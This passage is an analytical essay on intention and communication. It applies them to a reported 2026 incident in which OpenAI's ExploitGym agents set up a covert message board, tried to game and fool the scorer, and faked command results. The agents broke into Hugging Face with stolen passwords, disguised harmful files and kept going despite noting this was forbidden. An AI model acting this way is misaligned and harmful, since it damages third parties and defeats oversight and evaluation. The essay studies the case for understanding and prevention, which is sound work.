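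The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, operate the machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee is ready. If any of these steps were going to happen anyway, the robot could skip it.

The simple version can fail when someone acts for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make keeping the money just as good if she got them anyway. All three benefits are in this set, but the newsletter she gets for donating is not. An agent's beliefs also matter. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle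 dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

This definition requires more than goal-directedness, because it separates what an agent is after from the side effects that always come with it. But we can apply it only if we know what the agent values. A thermostat intends to warm the room if it values a warm room, and intends to get a certain sensor reading if it values that reading. We can't tell from the definition which of these it values, if either. Ward and colleagues also define intention in terms of behaviour alone. They show that the two definitions agree if the agent always adapts in the best way to changes in its surroundings. A thermostat doesn't adapt this way if it keeps running a heater that cools the room.

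The definition also leaves out commitment. Ward and colleagues say they mean the intention *with which* an agent acts, not intentions for the future, and their formal model contains only one decision. A man who decides tonight to walk to the bakery tomorrow can already plan around having bread. A mouse could satisfy their definition at every step by working out its best move afresh, without ever committing to a plan.

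We would need at least two decisions to test for commitment. Suppose equal pieces of cheese lie at the two ends of a corridor, and the mouse sets off for the one on the left. A gust of wind blows it back to the middle. If it works out each move afresh, it is as likely to go right as left, but if it had settled on the left-hand piece, it would go left again. Going left again would only begin to show commitment, because a program could do the same by storing the word "left", much as a thermostat with a timer stores tomorrow's setting.

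## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: inferring a motive from behaviour

In the summer of 2026, three people investigated hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were language models that could run commands on a computer and work on a task for days without supervision. The investigators had to work out what the agents had been after from the records the agents left behind. They could not experiment on the agents, whereas researchers who study a simulated mouse can move the cheese and watch what happens.

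### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. Retrieving the flag proves that the attack worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

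OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Impossible tasks seem to have started the trouble. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

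### A scorer that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. They could have submitted it and got a perfect score. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI had not set one up.

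Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. The agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given much the same account in July.

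Both motives would lead an agent to search Hugging Face's datasets, so we can't infer the motive from the search. Scheffler raised this problem about behaviour that fits several goals. The fact that the agents already had the flags helps distinguish the motives, because an agent that wanted only the right answer would have had nothing left to look for. However, a "solution" could also mean a working attack that used the intended weakness, which the agents didn't have. Many were confident that no such attack existed for their task, but perhaps not all were.

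Like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, the agents were responding to something that wasn't there, so a mistaken representation of how they would be judged must have guided them. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the LessWrong forum disagreed about how bad the mistake was. One said the agents had made up the scorer. Another replied that the published ExploitGym code does penalise answers obtained in an unintended way, and the first reader conceded that the agents' inference was reasonable.

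### Actions, reasoning and messages

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down before acting. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

The actions show how persistent the agents were and how readily they changed direction. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. But an agent that joins an attack may want to get the scorer's code or a solution, or just to do what the others are doing. The record of actions was also not entirely reliable, because in at least 96 transcripts an agent had faked the result of one of its own commands. Every case the investigators found, however, was a small test.

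The written reasoning is more specific. The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons they found.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
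| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI readers had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart and they didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

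Even a correct label describes only what an agent wrote. A model that has learned from human writing could produce a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway. Written reasoning is better evidence of motive when it explains a change of course. One agent, for example, prepared an experiment on the scorer, then estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of ruining its own task and would help in less than 5% of cases. It deleted the experiment minutes before submitting its answer.

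There is also some reason to think the agents weren't writing their reasoning for show. They worked hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but made no attempt to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it.

The messages are weaker evidence of motive because the agents wrote them to influence each other. One agent pressed another to go through with a dangerous experiment, saying that the other agent had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The message shows what the sender was trying to get the other agent to do, but the sender may not have believed what it said.

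The investigators could not test the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and how the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit. OpenAI later tested a model on ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. So a motive of this kind may depend heavily on the instructions an agent gets, and we should be careful about calling it a lasting trait of the model.

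### Three readings of "motivated"

If an intention is just feedback control, then saying that the agents were motivated to understand the scorer means that something in them compared the score they expected with a pass, and kept them working as long as they expected to fail. This would explain why agents with impossible tasks dominated the board. It also fits OpenAI's finding that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work, although more time would also give them more chances to find it by accident.

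If motives instead require plans and reasons, the claim is much stronger, because the agents would need commitments as well as errors to correct.

On the descriptive reading, saying that the agents "wanted to understand the scorer" only helps us predict what they did. We would expect them, for example, to lose interest in Hugging Face if they could learn nothing about scoring there. One of the main coordinators did seem to lose interest after others failed to find the connection it was looking for, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

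The first two readings predict different conduct in some situations.

| Situation | A feedback loop for the agent's own score | Plans and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that nobody will check how it got the flag | It submits the flag | It submits the flag and calls off the work it had assigned to others |
| It has promised to risk its own task and now has doubts | It backs out if it still has a chance of passing | It treats the promise as a reason to go ahead |
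| The next step might work, but another agent says it would be wrong | It takes the step | It may hold back |
| The benefit will come only after it has been shut down | It does nothing | It may act anyway |

Someone who favours the descriptive reading can choose a description to fit whichever result occurs, so these cases can neither refute her position nor support it.

Nobody told the agents that the strict scorer was imaginary, so the first situation did not arise, but the other three did. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. When another agent urged it to keep its word, it noted that the step was irreversible, wrote that "continuity and fairness says go", and decided to go ahead. The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment. The agent may also have thought it had little to lose by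 promising, because it already considered its own chances poor.

In another case, an agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for consent. A second agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The second agent had itself found the stolen passwords that made the attack possible, so its scruples were selective, but its objection about what was acceptable did change what the first agent did.

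The last situation seems hardest to explain as feedback control. Agents stop running once they submit an answer. Before submitting, some set up small programs to tell the others how the scorer behaved, and at least one noted that it would never see the result. That agent was in the same position as the woman who makes a will for her grandson, or the castaway who throws a bottle into the sea.

A control theorist could add a second loop, with the whole group's success as its goal, but would need independent evidence that it exists, as with the student who gave up surgery. OpenAI, which trained its models to work together using an official tool, thinks instead that the habit of cooperating carried over to situations where the tool was missing. If that is right, some of the apparent self-sacrifice may have been a habit that was rewarded in training, much like the pigeons' "conversation".

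The stronger reading also has a problem, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea of how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Many deliberated little before joining whichever project was under way. A few coordinators handed over notes, divided up work and set conditions for going ahead, so it is fairly natural to say they had plans. For most of the 700 agents, the evidence may support no more than that they joined in because the others were doing it and something useful might turn up.

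OpenAI also said, according to Fortune's July article, that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation. That may be true if it means they did not set out to harm Hugging Face. But under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, an agent also intends the means to its goal. Getting into Hugging Face's systems was a means, not a side effect, and some agents had written that they were not allowed to do this. One summed up its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it".

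### What kind of communication was it?

The agents revealed their presence to each other before they exchanged messages. They all downloaded software through the same internal service, and an agent that looked at the service's records could see what others had requested. The requests were cues, because the agents made them to get software and not to inform anyone. OpenAI found that communication began similarly in its training runs. Agents left notes as reminders to themselves or to test a system, and other agents that found the notes inferred that they were not alone. Training then reinforced the use of such channels. Cues turn into signals in animals in the same way, except that natural selection takes the place of reward.

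By July the messages were clearly signals. Nearly all began with "zz", probably because agents saw the list in reverse alphabetical order, which put those entries at the top. New conventions spread quickly. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July and announced it, but nobody ever used it. Another agent had the same idea a few hours later, and others copied it, including one that ended up with 124 entries in its mailbox. These agents could propose a convention and explain what it was for, whereas the urn players could arrive at one only through many rounds of luck and reward.

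Whether the agents also had communicative intentions depends partly on how far we trust their written reasoning. In the first message on the main board, an agent used an oddly named folder to ask for help with a task. The folder could help the sender only if another agent recognised it as a request. In this respect it resembles Grice's drawing more than his photograph. The sender had just written that other agents might be working on related problems and that it could leave messages for them. If that reasoning produced the message, the sender intended to get a response by having its request recognised, which is close to what Grice required.

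The agents also corrected misunderstandings. Some had set up automatic alerts to report when the scorer ran, and then set them off by accident. They apologised to the board, and one wrote that it had caused confusion and had to clear it up immediately. This resembles what the children did when they corrected an adult even though they already had the toy. It is weaker evidence, though, because a false alarm could have spoiled the group's research, so an agent that cared only about results would have corrected it too.

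On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another agent's name. At least 19 agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them, and they signed 429 messages in all. This is another sign that the agents kept track of how others understood them, because signing matters only to a sender that wants its audience to know whose message it is. However, at least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

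Not everything the agents sent was communication in Grice's sense. Thousands of entries came from automatic logging programs. When one of these programs stopped sending entries, the other agents learned that its computer had restarted. The program, like a fuel gauge, did not intend to tell them this, although the agent that wrote it may have. Agents also gave harmful files dull, innocent-sounding descriptions. This could work only if nobody at Hugging Face recognised their intention, just as the man who left the handkerchief needed the detective not to recognise his.

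### The case for restraint

A year before these reports, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warned against reading too much into this kind of evidence. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not want it to have, with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s. They argue that the ape research attributed human traits to animals too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They recommend that researchers who study scheming avoid these faults.

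The most striking evidence from July 2026 consists of short extracts that an AI system picked out of transcripts too long for anyone to read, just as "please Shelley move behind room" stood out from more than 1,500 sentences. The table of reasons improves on anecdotes, but its labels come from the agents' own words. A better check would be to show human readers the actions without the reasoning, ask them what each agent was trying to achieve, and see how often they inferred the same motive.

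The agents' language also encourages us to see a mind. One agent that discovered the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!" Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this effect "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence but need not have intentions like ours. OpenAI is similarly careful in one place in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it attributes the goals to the tasks by describing the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

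Critics of the ape research doubted that the animals had done what people claimed, whereas nobody doubts that the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also has to stop it from happening again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove such behaviour and how training produced them.

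The best argument for inferring a motive is that different motives call for different remedies. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI should keep solutions out of reach. If they wanted to get past a strict scorer, removing the impossible tasks or telling the agents how scoring works would help. If they were following a habit of probing whatever system they were in, neither change would help much, and OpenAI would have to stop rewarding the habit. OpenAI reports that this kind of probing earned rewards in training and became more common in one of the runs that produced the research model.

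This is a good reason to talk about goals, but it doesn't rebut Summerfield and colleagues, who object to careless attributions, not testable ones. It is also a limited reason, because to choose between the remedies OpenAI needs to know what would change the agents' behaviour, not whether they had commitments or meant what they wrote. Some precautions, such as better barriers between agents and the internet, should work whatever the motive was.

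### Law without intentions

Courts often have to decide whether someone intended a harm, since intention can make the difference between a crime and an accident. When a machine causes the harm, a rule that requires intention may apply to nobody if the machine has no intentions and the people responsible for it did not intend what it did.

In 2024 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed that the law treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions and judge their conduct by objective standards. An objective standard compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. If a driver hits a pedestrian because she was looking at her phone, a court can find her negligent without deciding what was in her mind. In a case involving AI, a court would look at the people who build and use the system and the precautions they took.

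The July incident shows why this is attractive. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened, so OpenAI can hardly have intended it. But we can still ask whether it was careful enough. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test need not be stopped. In early July the company found that agents had taken control of that service. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents set up a new board. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Lawyers would have to decide whether this was negligent, but they could do so without knowing what the agents wanted.

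Motives might still matter indirectly. A reasonable company guards against foreseeable harm, and harm is easier to foresee if we know that agents given impossible tasks tend to look for ways to cheat. For this purpose, a description that reliably predicts the agents' behaviour would be enough.

Objective standards are harder to apply to wrongs that seem to be defined partly by intention, such as fraud. When an agent gave a harmful file an innocent description, a court that followed Ayres and Balkin could ask whether the description would have misled a reasonable reader and whether the people who ran the agent should have prevented it, but not whether the agent meant to deceive. The answers would probably be enough to decide who should pay for the damage, but not whether the agent had lied.
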